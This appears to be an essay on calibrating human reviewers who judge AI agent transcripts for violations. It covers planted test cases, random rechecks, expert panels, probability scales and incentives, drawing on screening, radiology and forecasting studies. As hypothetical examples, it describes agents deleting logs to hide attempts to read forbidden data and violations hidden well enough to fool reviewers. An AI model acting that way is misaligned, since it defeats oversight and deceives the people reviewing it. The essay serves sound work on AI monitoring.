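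Discrimination did not improve more in that group than in the others. Participants had copied the system's general level of caution without learning which images warranted it. The final test took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. If the same thing happens in AI review, a monitor that displays probabilities could shift a reviewer's estimates even when the reviewer is supposed to judge independently.

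### From quiz questions to agent transcripts

Nobody appears to have published a trial of calibration training for people who review AI behavior. The nearest study is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people who stated probabilities for transcripts of AI research had an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

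Experience alone may not make reviewers better calibrated. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) measured how often corrections to AI output survived, and found that the rate stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth. The paper concludes that calibration is a stable trait, and that organizations should measure it and assign work accordingly instead of expecting it to develop on the job. But the survival of corrections is only an indirect sign of calibration, and a rate that starts near 99% has little room to rise. Individual differences do matter. Some of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were naturally well calibrated, and Martin and Mandel found that people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated, although they did not improve more than others. An organization could test candidates before deciding whom to train.

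A more basic difficulty is that most training studies used general knowledge questions and a scale from 50% to 100%. Someone who knows nothing about a quiz question should answer 50%, but a reviewer who has learned nothing from a transcript should report the base rate, which may be 1% or far lower. A reviewer told to "be less certain" should therefore move toward the base rate, rather than toward 50% as on a quiz.

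No experiment has tested what happens when people carry the quiz habit into AI review, but arithmetic suggests the effect could be serious. Suppose a reviewer learns to move every answer one-twelfth of the way toward 50%. On a quiz, this changes 90% to 87%, a small and often useful correction. In AI review, it changes a correct 1% to 5%. Over 1,000 such cases, the reviewer's estimates would add up to about 50 violations when only ten were real. An organization that investigated every case rated above 3% would open all 1,000 instead of none.

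The same habit that turns a correct 1% into 5% would turn a correct 0.1% into 4.3%, so two cases whose risks differ tenfold would receive nearly the same estimate. The usual measure, the Brier score, would barely reveal the problem, because the shift from 1% to 5% adds less than 0.002 to the expected score.

Stone and Opel's experiment makes such a habit plausible. Their students could use the whole scale from 0 to 100%, but after performance feedback they gave most of their answers between 30% and 70%. That range suited difficult slides with two possible answers, but a reviewer of AI behavior who avoided probabilities below 30% would report serious suspicion in nearly every innocent case.

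Advice to avoid extremes would also fail to correct the most obvious error in reviewing flagged cases. In the earlier example, fewer than 2% of the cases the monitor flagged were real violations. A reviewer who gives each one a 50% chance of being a violation is already as far from both extremes as possible. This reviewer needs to learn how often flags are wrong and adjust from there. The tournament training, which taught forecasters to begin with base rates, comes closer to teaching this than a course built on trivia.

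Even a course designed for rare events would run into a problem with events that are not independent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who receive no outcome feedback can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose 100 sessions by the same version of an agent all contain the same odd deletion. The reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the deletion is a harmless routine of that version and a 10% chance that it always hides a violation. The reviewer can then reasonably give each session a 10% chance of being a violation. But either none of the sessions or all of them will prove to be violations, so the reviewer will look badly calibrated in either case.

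Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", even though Lichtenstein had co-written the best-known training study. Their argument is weaker when people receive feedback, because a reviewer who learned that the first of 100 deletions was harmless would lower the estimated chance of harm for the other 99. It still matters for AI review, where thousands of sessions may come from copies of one model with the same tendencies. A course for reviewers would need practice cases from many different agents and situations, or a few shared causes could determine everyone's score.

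## Giving reviewers feedback when real cases are rare

Reviewers can practice on cases with known answers in a training course, but they rarely learn the right answers in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts a day for 220 days a year, and one in 1,000 contains a violation. The reviewer will see 22 violations among 22,000 transcripts. If the reviewer flags 15 of them, investigators will probably confirm those. The other seven will be mixed in with thousands of harmless transcripts that the reviewer passed, and the reviewer won't find out about them unless someone reopens them.

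This feedback is one-sided because it comes only from cases that are investigated. A reviewer who gives a case 40% and sees it investigated learns something about whether 40% was too high, but one who gives 0.1% to cases that nobody investigates can't discover that the right figure was 0.5%. A reviewer who passes too many cases will therefore have few visible mistakes on record. Even an investigation may be inconclusive, as Zhang's case of the removed integration test showed.

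Searchers become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and even complete and truthful feedback adds to this reluctance. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. They suggest this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was the right answer. Reviewers who can only flag or pass will miss more violations as they become more reluctant to flag. Reviewers who report probabilities need to learn how rare violations are, so for them part of the shift is an improvement, as long as the organization is willing to act on low probabilities.

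### How a planted case works

A planted case is a test case with a known answer, mixed into a reviewer's ordinary work. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that plants simulated attacks in a security operations center (SOC). The principle comes from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory where scientists inject artificial signals to check that the detectors would pick up a real one.

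The first step is to create an artificial case. SAIBERSOC has a library of recorded network traffic from different stages of attacks, such as a scan for open connections or the download of malicious software. An operator combines several recordings into one attack and changes the addresses to fit the organization's network. Those addresses serve as the answer key. For AI review, an engineer could run a coding agent in a copy of the company's systems and instruct it to try to open a forbidden database, then delete the log of the attempt. The engineer would then know what the agent was trying to do, which is rarely possible to establish in a real case. Before reviewers see the transcript, the engineer would have to remove the instruction and anything in the agent's reasoning that refers to it.

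The second step is to mix in the planted case at an unpredictable time. Sending it through the AI monitor first tests the monitor and the reviewer together, but some planted cases will never reach the reviewer. Sending it straight to the reviewer tests the reviewer alone, but the reviewer may see cases that the monitor would not have sent.

The organization should reveal the answer after the reviewer submits a probability but before anyone acts on that estimate. Otherwise, a colleague may suspend an agent that did nothing wrong.

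A score based only on planted violations favors a reviewer who calls everything a violation, so the organization also has to look at the reviewer's ordinary cases. Suppose a reviewer assigns a 20% probability of violation to one in ten planted violations and one in 100 ordinary cases. Among 10,000 ordinary cases, 100 will get 20%. If ten of the 10,000 are real violations, and they are as hard to recognize as the planted ones, about one of the ten will be among those 100. So when this reviewer says 20% for an ordinary case, the actual probability is about 1%. The organization can tell the reviewer this without investigating all 100 cases, but it needs an estimate of the base rate of violations.

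### Whether planted cases improve detection

Airports have the longest experience with planted cases. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and records their hit rate, the share of planted threats they find. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the planted threats.

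A high score on planted threats doesn't show that planting helps screeners find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the planting system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can check little of this.

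In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets in laboratory searches, including working in pairs and slowing down their responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. The researchers interrupted a long run of trials with rare targets and no feedback by adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues think people used the bursts to judge how common targets were in general.

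*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared planted trials given in one burst with planted trials scattered through the session. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered, raised the hit rate on the original displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so this experiment did not reproduce the increase in false alarms that Wolfe's team had found. Scattered cases also let an organization notice when a reviewer's performance drops during a shift.

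The researchers planted a lot of targets, however. In the scattered version, one display in six was planted, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a later experiment with 81 students, planting raised the hit rate from 69% to 74%, and frequently planted targets became easier to find even when nobody revealed the answers. Planting apparently works largely by making targets seem more common than they are. That helps people who have to find targets, but it's a problem for people who have to estimate how likely they are. Feedback still had some value, because without it the students got no better at finding targets that were planted less often.

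An alternative to planting test cases is to have two people review each case. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did not improve detection compared with this approach.

Rosso and colleagues used planted attacks to measure performance, not to train people. They had 124 students work in 63 groups as SOC analysts for 50 minutes, during which two simulated attacks took place. Some groups used a detection system with its standard rules. The others used the same system with 14% of the active rules switched off, mostly rules that weren't relevant to the university, such as those about chat software. Of the groups with the standard rules, 57% reported at least one attack, compared with 71% of those with fewer rules. The harder attack set off only one high-priority alert, and the odds of reporting it were three times as high with fewer rules.

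A score on planted cases therefore depends on the tools as well as the person, and a reviewer with a noisy monitor may score badly for that reason alone. The experiment also shows that planted attacks reveal little about false alarms. Of the 162 incidents that students reported, 114 were unrelated to the planted attacks. Most were probably harmless, since the researchers had found no sign of real attacks in the background traffic, but they could not rule them out. The students also knew that at least one attack was coming and lost nothing by reporting too much.

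### What people learn from the share of planted cases

Practice with too many targets can lead people to raise more false alarms. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets of simulated emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, meaning they tried to trick people into revealing information. According to *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, the 298 participants first judged ten emails, two of them phishing. They then judged 40 training emails, learning the right answer after each, and finally ten more emails, again including two phishing emails. The more phishing emails people had seen in training, the more they caught in the final test, and the more often they mistook harmless emails for phishing.

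In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) repeated the experiment with 297 people who lost a point for each wrong answer. The penalty made no significant difference. Across both experiments, the share of phishing emails in training changed people's response bias but had no significant effect on their sensitivity. Their overconfidence fell after training with 25% phishing emails but rose after training with 50% or 75%.

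This is fairly direct evidence that practice with too many violations can harm calibration. It is limited because each person judged only two phishing emails in the final test and rated their confidence in a verdict instead of giving the probability that an email was phishing. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (2023), Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues found that detailed feedback improved people's ability to tell phishing from harmless emails more than feedback that gave only the right answer. The message that reveals a planted case should therefore point to the evidence, such as the refused database request 200 steps before the deletion.

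The effects of a practice set can also outlast the session. For *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe collected judgments from 803 people, many of them medical students, on whether images of skin lesions showed cancer. Each block had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% showed cancer, and gave feedback on either every image or none. After a block with feedback, people were more willing to call a lesion cancer in the next block if 50% of the images had shown cancer, and less willing if 20% had. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one, and people's ability to tell cancers from other lesions hardly changed in any condition.

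The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't depend significantly on the time between the two blocks, which could be a day or more. So a reviewer who practices on a half-and-half set on Monday may still be too suspicious on Tuesday.

### Correcting for the practice base rate

If reviewers carry the base rate of a practice set into ordinary work, an organization can correct their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of an innocent case. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The odds for a case are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times as likely that evidence is in a violation as in an innocent case. The evidence in a transcript is equally strong wherever the reviewer reads it, so only the base rate has to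 change:

Real odds = stated odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

Suppose a reviewer practiced on a set in which half the cases were violations, and now gives a case a 90% chance of being a violation. The stated odds are 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds in the practice set were 1 to 1. If one ordinary case in 1,000 is a violation, the real base-rate odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The table gives the corrected figures for two practice sets.

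| Stated probability | Real probability after practice with 50% violations | Real probability after practice with 5% violations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 99% | 9% | 65% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 95% |

The correction keeps the cases in the same order, but it requires reviewers to be very precise about probabilities near 100%. On a half-and-half practice set, it hardly matters whether a reviewer says 99% or 99.9%. For ordinary work, the correction turns those answers into 9% and 50%, and an organization might treat two such cases very differently. Few people could learn that distinction from a course, and checking whether they had would take thousands of practice cases. A practice set with fewer violations needs a smaller correction, but reviewers then have to read more cases for each violation they see.

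The formula also assumes that the reviewer has fully adopted the practice base rate. Wolfe's experiment and the phishing studies show that people shift toward it, but not that they adopt it fully. Suppose a reviewer already knows that violations are rare and correctly says 0.9%. Applying the formula would lower that to about 0.0009%, a thousand times too low. To check whether a correction is needed, the organization can average the reviewer's probabilities over many ordinary cases. A calibrated reviewer's average should be close to the base rate among those cases, so an average of 0.1% would suggest that no correction is needed, while an average of 5% would suggest that the reviewer still assumes violations are common.

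Cases planted in ordinary work cause a smaller version of the same problem. If an organization adds ten planted violations to 1,000 cases that contain one real violation, the queue contains 11 violations and 999 innocent cases. When a reviewer who is calibrated for this queue gives a case a 10% chance of being a violation, the odds are 1/9. The correction divides these odds by 11, so an ordinary case with the same evidence has odds of 1/99, or a 1% chance of being a violation.

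### How planted cases can mislead

Planted cases test the wrong skill if reviewers can tell they are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. In 34% of the images, the threat was in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

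If screeners had caught all the unrealistic images, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean 82% on the rest. The true difference is probably smaller, because an image that looks odd on close inspection may not stand out at a busy checkpoint. Reviewers could recognize a planted transcript by an unfamiliar project name or a user account that appears only in tests. Before using such transcripts, an organization could test whether a few reviewers can tell them from real ones, and rework them if the reviewers do better than chance.

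A reviewer's score also depends on how hard the planted cases are. In an eight-month phishing experiment reported by SC Media, about 30% of users clicked on a link about a change to the vacation policy. "Whoever controls the lures controls the failure rates," said Mirian, one of the researchers. Just over half of the users failed at least once, so punishing every failure would have meant punishing most of the staff. A reviewer's hit rate can likewise fall from one month to the next just because the planted cases became harder.

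Planted cases also resemble violations that somebody has already thought of. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for two targets, T and O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain the difference. Reviewers who see many planted log deletions might likewise get better at spotting log deletions but not misleading summaries. But planted cases don't have to match real ones exactly. Wolfe's team found that detection improved even though the guns and knives in its bursts were different from the weapons in the other trials.

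Varying the planted cases should help, and teaching reviewers what harmless cases look like might too. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items instead of threats, and could then search simulated bags effectively. A reviewer who knows an agent's routine well may notice an unfamiliar kind of violation because it doesn't fit, but this knowledge goes out of date when the agent changes.

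Planting one violation a day would add about 1% to the work of the reviewer with 100 cases a day and provide 220 known violations a year, ten times the number of real ones. Planting them at the rate used in the letter-search experiment, one case in six, would add 20 cases a day. No experiment shows whether one planted case in 100 would improve detection as one in six did, but it would still give the reviewer feedback.

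### Rechecking passed cases

Planted cases can't show the real base rate or the kinds of violations that nobody imagined. To learn about either, someone has to reopen a random sample of the cases that reviewers passed. The sample needs to be random because colleagues who reopen only the cases that look odd to them will tend to overlook the same violations as the reviewer.

Random rechecks find few violations when violations are rare, but suspicion probabilities can make them more efficient. Suppose an organization investigates only cases rated above 20%, which leaves 10,000 uninvestigated, and it can recheck 300 of those. The table shows how many violations it should expect to find if the reviewer is calibrated and the rechecks miss nothing.

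| Stated probability | Cases | Violations | Found by rechecking 300 at random | Found by rechecking 100 from each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 28 | 0.84 | 11.1 |

A simple random sample would probably find one violation or none. Sampling each row separately should find about 11, which is enough to show whether "10%" is roughly right. To estimate the total number of violations, the organization has to weight each finding by the number of cases it represents. A violation in the first row's sample would count as 90, so finding just one could greatly change the estimated base rate.

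The 0.1% estimates in the first row remain the hardest to check. If 100 rechecks find no violation, the true rate could still be about 3%, thirty times the estimate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 rechecks without a violation, the same number as for any other sample. An organization could get that many by pooling rechecks from many reviewers, but it would then learn how accurate the team's 0.1% estimates are as a group, not how accurate any one reviewer's are.

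### Expert panels as the answer key

Someone has to decide the right answer for rechecks and disputed cases. An organization could give each case to three experts who read it separately and have more evidence than the reviewer had, such as a backup of the deleted log or the database's access records. They should record their verdicts before discussing it, so that one confident expert doesn't decide the case for everyone.

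There is little direct evidence on how often experts agree about an AI agent's intentions, and figures from related work suggest it would be unwise to assume they do. Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 SOC analysts, who reached the right verdict 83% of the time. If two such analysts made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 72% of cases, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Experts who share a blind spot would agree more often but be no more accurate.

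Agreement also depends on the question. The airport screeners rated how realistic planted images were, not whether a bag contained a threat. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their ratings was 0.84 for whether a scenario was unrealistic but only 0.04 for whether the threat looked distorted. The second figure is low partly because almost nobody reported any distortion, and the few who did were usually alone in doing so.

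When violations are rare, a high rate of agreement between experts can also be misleading. Two experts who each pick 1% of cases at random and call them violations will agree on 98% of all cases, because they both pass nearly everything. It is more informative to measure how often the second expert confirms a violation that the first one found, which would be 1% for this pair.

If two of three experts call a case a violation, the organization can enter two-thirds as the outcome in the Brier score, because scoring the case as a certain violation would teach reviewers to be more confident than the panel was. Reviewers then get their best expected score by predicting the share of experts who will see a violation. That share is a reasonable substitute for the truth when the experts have better evidence than the reviewers, but if an agent has hidden a violation well enough to fool the panel, reviewers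 will learn from the feedback to miss it too.

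## How to ask for a suspicion probability and reward an honest one

Feedback helps only if the reviewer and the people who supply the answer are judging the same event. An expert panel like the one described earlier can settle a claim such as "Three experts with the full logs would call this deletion a deliberate breach of the agent's instructions." Just calling the deletion "suspicious" is not enough, because that claim can never turn out true or false. The organization also has to define whose instructions count and what makes a breach deliberate. For example, it might call a breach deliberate if the agent had read that the action was forbidden and took it anyway.

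Professional analysts often miss this standard. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined six years of forecasts by 15 Canadian intelligence analysts. About a fifth of the 1,943 forecasts with a numerical probability had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely.

### Likelihood, harm and intent

A single "suspicion" score can lead reviewers to mix how likely a breach is with how bad it would be. Suppose a reviewer gives 30% to two kinds of case. In the first, an agent touched a customer database. The chance of a deliberate breach is 2%, but the reviewer raises the number because the damage would be enormous. In the second, an agent skipped a required code comment. The chance of a deliberate breach is 60%, but the reviewer lowers the number because nobody would be hurt.

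If a month brings 100 cases of each kind, about 62 of the 200 will be breaches, and the reviewer will look almost perfectly calibrated. If the next month brings 190 of the first kind and ten of the second, only about ten of the 200 will be breaches, and the reviewer will look badly overconfident even though they judged every case as before. No formula can correct these numbers, because the reviewer is using 30% to report two different beliefs.

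A report form can keep the questions apart. Here is one filled in for the deleted log file.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that the panel would find any breach of instructions | 8% |
| Chance that the panel would find a deliberate breach | 3% |
| Harm if the breach was deliberate | Severe: it would hide an attempt to read payment data |
| Main reason for the estimate | The disk was nearly full, and the agent deleted only the oldest log |
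| Missing evidence | No backup of the deleted log |

The second answer can't be higher than the first, so software can catch some mistakes. The last row is there because a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, note that most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure. Intelligence analysts often treat probability and confidence as the same thing. A reviewer might say 3% after reading everything, or because the crucial log is missing and they have little evidence beyond the base rate. Sending someone to look for a backup is worthwhile only in the second case.

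### Words and percentages

Answers in words are the easiest to give but the hardest to check. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs' report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The general who wrote it meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

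Different professions also attach different numbers to similar words. In one Canadian forecast, "very unlikely" meant 10%. Radiologists call a breast lesion "probably benign" only if the chance of cancer is 2% or less, while in everyday speech "probably" may mean little more than 60%. An organization can publish a list of terms with fixed meanings, but the list helps only if people use it. An American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election explained 14 such terms and used none of them in its key judgments.

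Percentages avoid these misunderstandings, but they are worth using only if people can make fine distinctions. To test this, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team described earlier, and rounded each one to the middle of a wider band. The table shows how much this worsened the Brier score on the median question.

| | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
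|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2%) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Sorting probabilities into two bands, as a flag or a pass does, lost information for every group. Sorting them into seven lost almost none for untrained people. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their scores were already so good that a small absolute change was a large percentage. Training, teamwork and the number of questions answered predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the scale, while education and skill with numbers did not. An organization therefore has little reason to excuse reviewers from giving probabilities because they say they aren't good at math.

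The forecasters all answered in percentages, and the researchers rounded their answers afterwards. People who choose between seven words might do better or worse. The events were also far more common than violations are in AI review, which matters because the lowest of seven equal bands covers everything from 0 to 14%.

### How radiologists use fixed bands

Breast radiologists already use probability bands designed for a rare and serious finding. They assign each mammogram a category from the American College of Radiology's (ACR) BI-RADS system. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives every category a likelihood of cancer and a next step.

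| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negative, and 2, benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3, probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | New images in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A, low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C, high suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

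The bands are narrow at the low end, where the next step changes. A radiologist who needs more images or an older mammogram can mark the case incomplete instead of guessing. The same option would suit a reviewer whose transcript is missing a log.

In large samples, cancer rates in category 3 have stayed within the range that defines the category. RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020) reports that 810 of 43,628 women in this category, or 1.86%, were found to have cancer within two years. Radiology Business' *'Probably benign' BI-RADS 3 category has high utilization, low cancer yield* reports a rate of 0.91% in a different group, women who had diagnostic mammograms.

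But an upper limit is easy to meet. A radiologist could move thousands of obviously harmless findings into category 3, and the category's cancer rate would only fall. The radiologist Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that many colleagues are startled to find 20% or 30% of their cases in a category that should hold very few. A category that means "wait and look again" may attract anyone who would rather not decide, and a review form with a "keep watching" box would probably have the same problem.

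The suspicious categories have a more mixed record. The next table compares four papers: *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion Categorized by Age*, from a Thai hospital; *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI); *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women*; and *The value of MRI for downgrading of breast suspicious lesions*, which gives rates for ultrasound.

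| Share that were cancer | 4A (2–10%) | 4B (10–50%) | 4C (50–95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai hospital | 4.1% | 29.8% | 76.7% |
| MRI | 14.2% | 41.2% | 77.2% |
| Mexican women | 17.5% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Ultrasound | 24.1% | 73.2% | – |

The rates rise with the category in every row, so these radiologists discriminated well. Their calibration varied, and in three of the four studies 4A lesions were cancer more often than the band allows. Some of the excess comes from small samples (the Mexican study had 100 lesions) and from the choice of patients, since the ultrasound study left out many benign findings. Another reason, according to the ultrasound study, is that some doctors pick a lower subcategory to spare patients anxiety. A reviewer might likewise lower a number to spare a colleague whose agent is under suspicion. Printing a likelihood beside each category evidently doesn't calibrate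 the people who use it, so each organization has to check its own rates.

### Chances below 1%

BI-RADS does not divide the range between "essentially 0%" and 2%, where most cases in AI review would fall. The Canadian analysts' scale had only the values 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%, so an analyst who thought the probability was 3% had to write 0 or 10%. Rounding to whole percentages turns both 0.1% and 0.4% into 0%.

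A better scale for rare events would about triple the probability at each step, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300, and so on up to 1 in 3, with a few steps above that. The difference between 0.1% and 1% looks tiny on a percentage scale, but among 10,000 cases it is the difference between 10 violations and 100. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, describes a related method that rounds odds instead of probabilities.

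The form could also print the base rate and have reviewers estimate how much more or less likely this case is to be a violation than an average one. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and this transcript seems 30 times as likely to be one, the probability is 3%. Reviewers see ordinary transcripts all day, so they may find this comparison easier than directly stating a small probability such as 0.3%.

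Nobody seems to have tested either idea on reviewers, and Friedman and colleagues give some reason for doubt. When they rounded all estimates below about 14% to the middle of that band, the superforecasters' median Brier score became 32% worse, but the median for all forecasters improved slightly, and by 7.5% under the log score. Many ordinary forecasters' lowest probabilities were apparently too low. But the log calculation treated 0% as 1%, so it can't show whether anyone could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100. Until an organization has enough pooled results to find out, it could treat everything below 1 in 1,000 as a single band.

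### What happens when only misses are punished

Reviewers won't give honest numbers, even on a well-designed form, if honesty can get them into trouble. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem with banks that must report suspicious transactions to the American government. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that neither launderers nor banks can be sure what counts.

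In the model, the bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. It then files a report or doesn't. The government sees only whether a report exists, and decides how hard to investigate. If it successfully prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer. The bank therefore reports even a transaction that looks innocent whenever

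chance of laundering × chance that an investigation uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

As fines rise from zero, the bank starts to report the transactions with a bad signal, and prosecutions increase. Once fines are high enough, the bank reports everything, so the reports carry no information and prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at without any reports.

The same inequality applies to a reviewer who is blamed only for misses. Suppose flagging a case takes $5 worth of effort, half of all missed violations come to light, and the reviewer would pay $50,000 to avoid being blamed for one. Flagging then makes sense for the reviewer whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 5 ÷ (0.5 × 50,000), or 0.02%. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, the reviewer should flag every case that doesn't look unusually innocent.

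Takáts assumes that a bank can't tell the government how suspicious each transaction is. Suspicion probabilities remove that limit. But Takáts also assumes that nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew, and a single probability doesn't solve that problem. A frightened reviewer can report 10% instead of 0.1% as easily as they can flag instead of pass, and only a long record of answers would expose the habit.

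Takáts offers suggestive evidence. Fines by the agency that collects the reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed level. The agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion. These are national trends over a few years that included the attacks of September 11, 2001, so other changes could have reduced prosecutions.

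Results from Europe are mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reporting rose and the quality of information fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is stronger evidence than a national trend, and it suggests that pressure can also make people look harder. The danger Takáts describes comes from punishing misses heavily and false alarms not at all.

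### Accountability and timid forecasts

The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical officials. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts that had clear outcomes and found excellent discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.94, and good calibration. The remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, which was greater for forecasts that were difficult or mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts careful not to overstate.

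In Policy Options, they also offer the simpler explanation that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. That fits the overall result, but not the greater underconfidence on difficult questions. Kelly and Mandel's true-or-false results weaken the case for accountability as an explanation, because their analysts were underconfident despite having little reason to fear blame. Fear of blame may add to the caution, but it can't be the whole cause.

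An underconfident reviewer of AI agents gives innocent cases probabilities that are too high, such as 3% where 0.1% would be right. Fear of missing a real case also raises these numbers. The two may have different effects when the evidence of wrongdoing is strong, because an underconfident reviewer says 60% instead of 95%, while a reviewer afraid of a miss has no reason to lower the number.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

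In theory, an organization could counter these pressures by paying reviewers according to a proper score, because honest answers then earn the highest expected pay. Suppose a reviewer reads 22,000 cases a year, of which one in 1,000 is a violation, and receives a bonus of $10,000 × (1 − average Brier score).

A reviewer who writes 0.1% on every case without opening one can expect a bonus of $9,990. The selective reviewer from the earlier example, who reads carefully and gives 30% to a small group containing most of the violations, can expect about $1.80 more. Someone who believed each case had a 1% chance of being a violation but wrote 0.1% would expect to lose 81 cents a year by doing so. Luck, mainly in how many hard cases arrive, would typically move the selective reviewer's bonus by about $1.50. Multiplying the bonus by 1,000 would make the reward for reading worth having, but it would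 also multiply the effect of luck.

If the organization never reopens the cases that reviewers pass, it will count those cases as innocent, and a reviewer can improve their score by giving 0% to anything that nobody is likely to investigate. The organization therefore has to recheck a random sample of passed cases before it ties pay to the score.

Planted cases increase how much reviewers can earn by telling violations apart from other cases. If only planted cases count toward pay and one in six is a violation, a reviewer who always tells them apart can expect about $1,400 more than one who always answers "one in six". But reviewers would then maximize their expected pay by giving the chance that a case is a violation assuming it was planted, so the organization would have to convert their numbers with the base-rate correction described earlier.

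Ranking reviewers is worse than paying them by score, because a prize for first place rewards gambling. Suppose ten reviewers all believe a disputed case has a 40% chance of being a violation. If they all report 40%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 30% instead, that reviewer has a 60% chance of winning outright, because they win whenever the case isn't a violation. The dishonest report worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01.

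A bonus of a few dollars won't outweigh the fear of losing a job over one miss. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that the Brier score treats errors in both directions as equally bad, but the public does not. An analyst whose only error is failing to predict a world war can expect no praise. When politicians attack an agency for a mistake, its analysts find it easiest to avoid repeating that mistake, so they raise the alarm more or less readily without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

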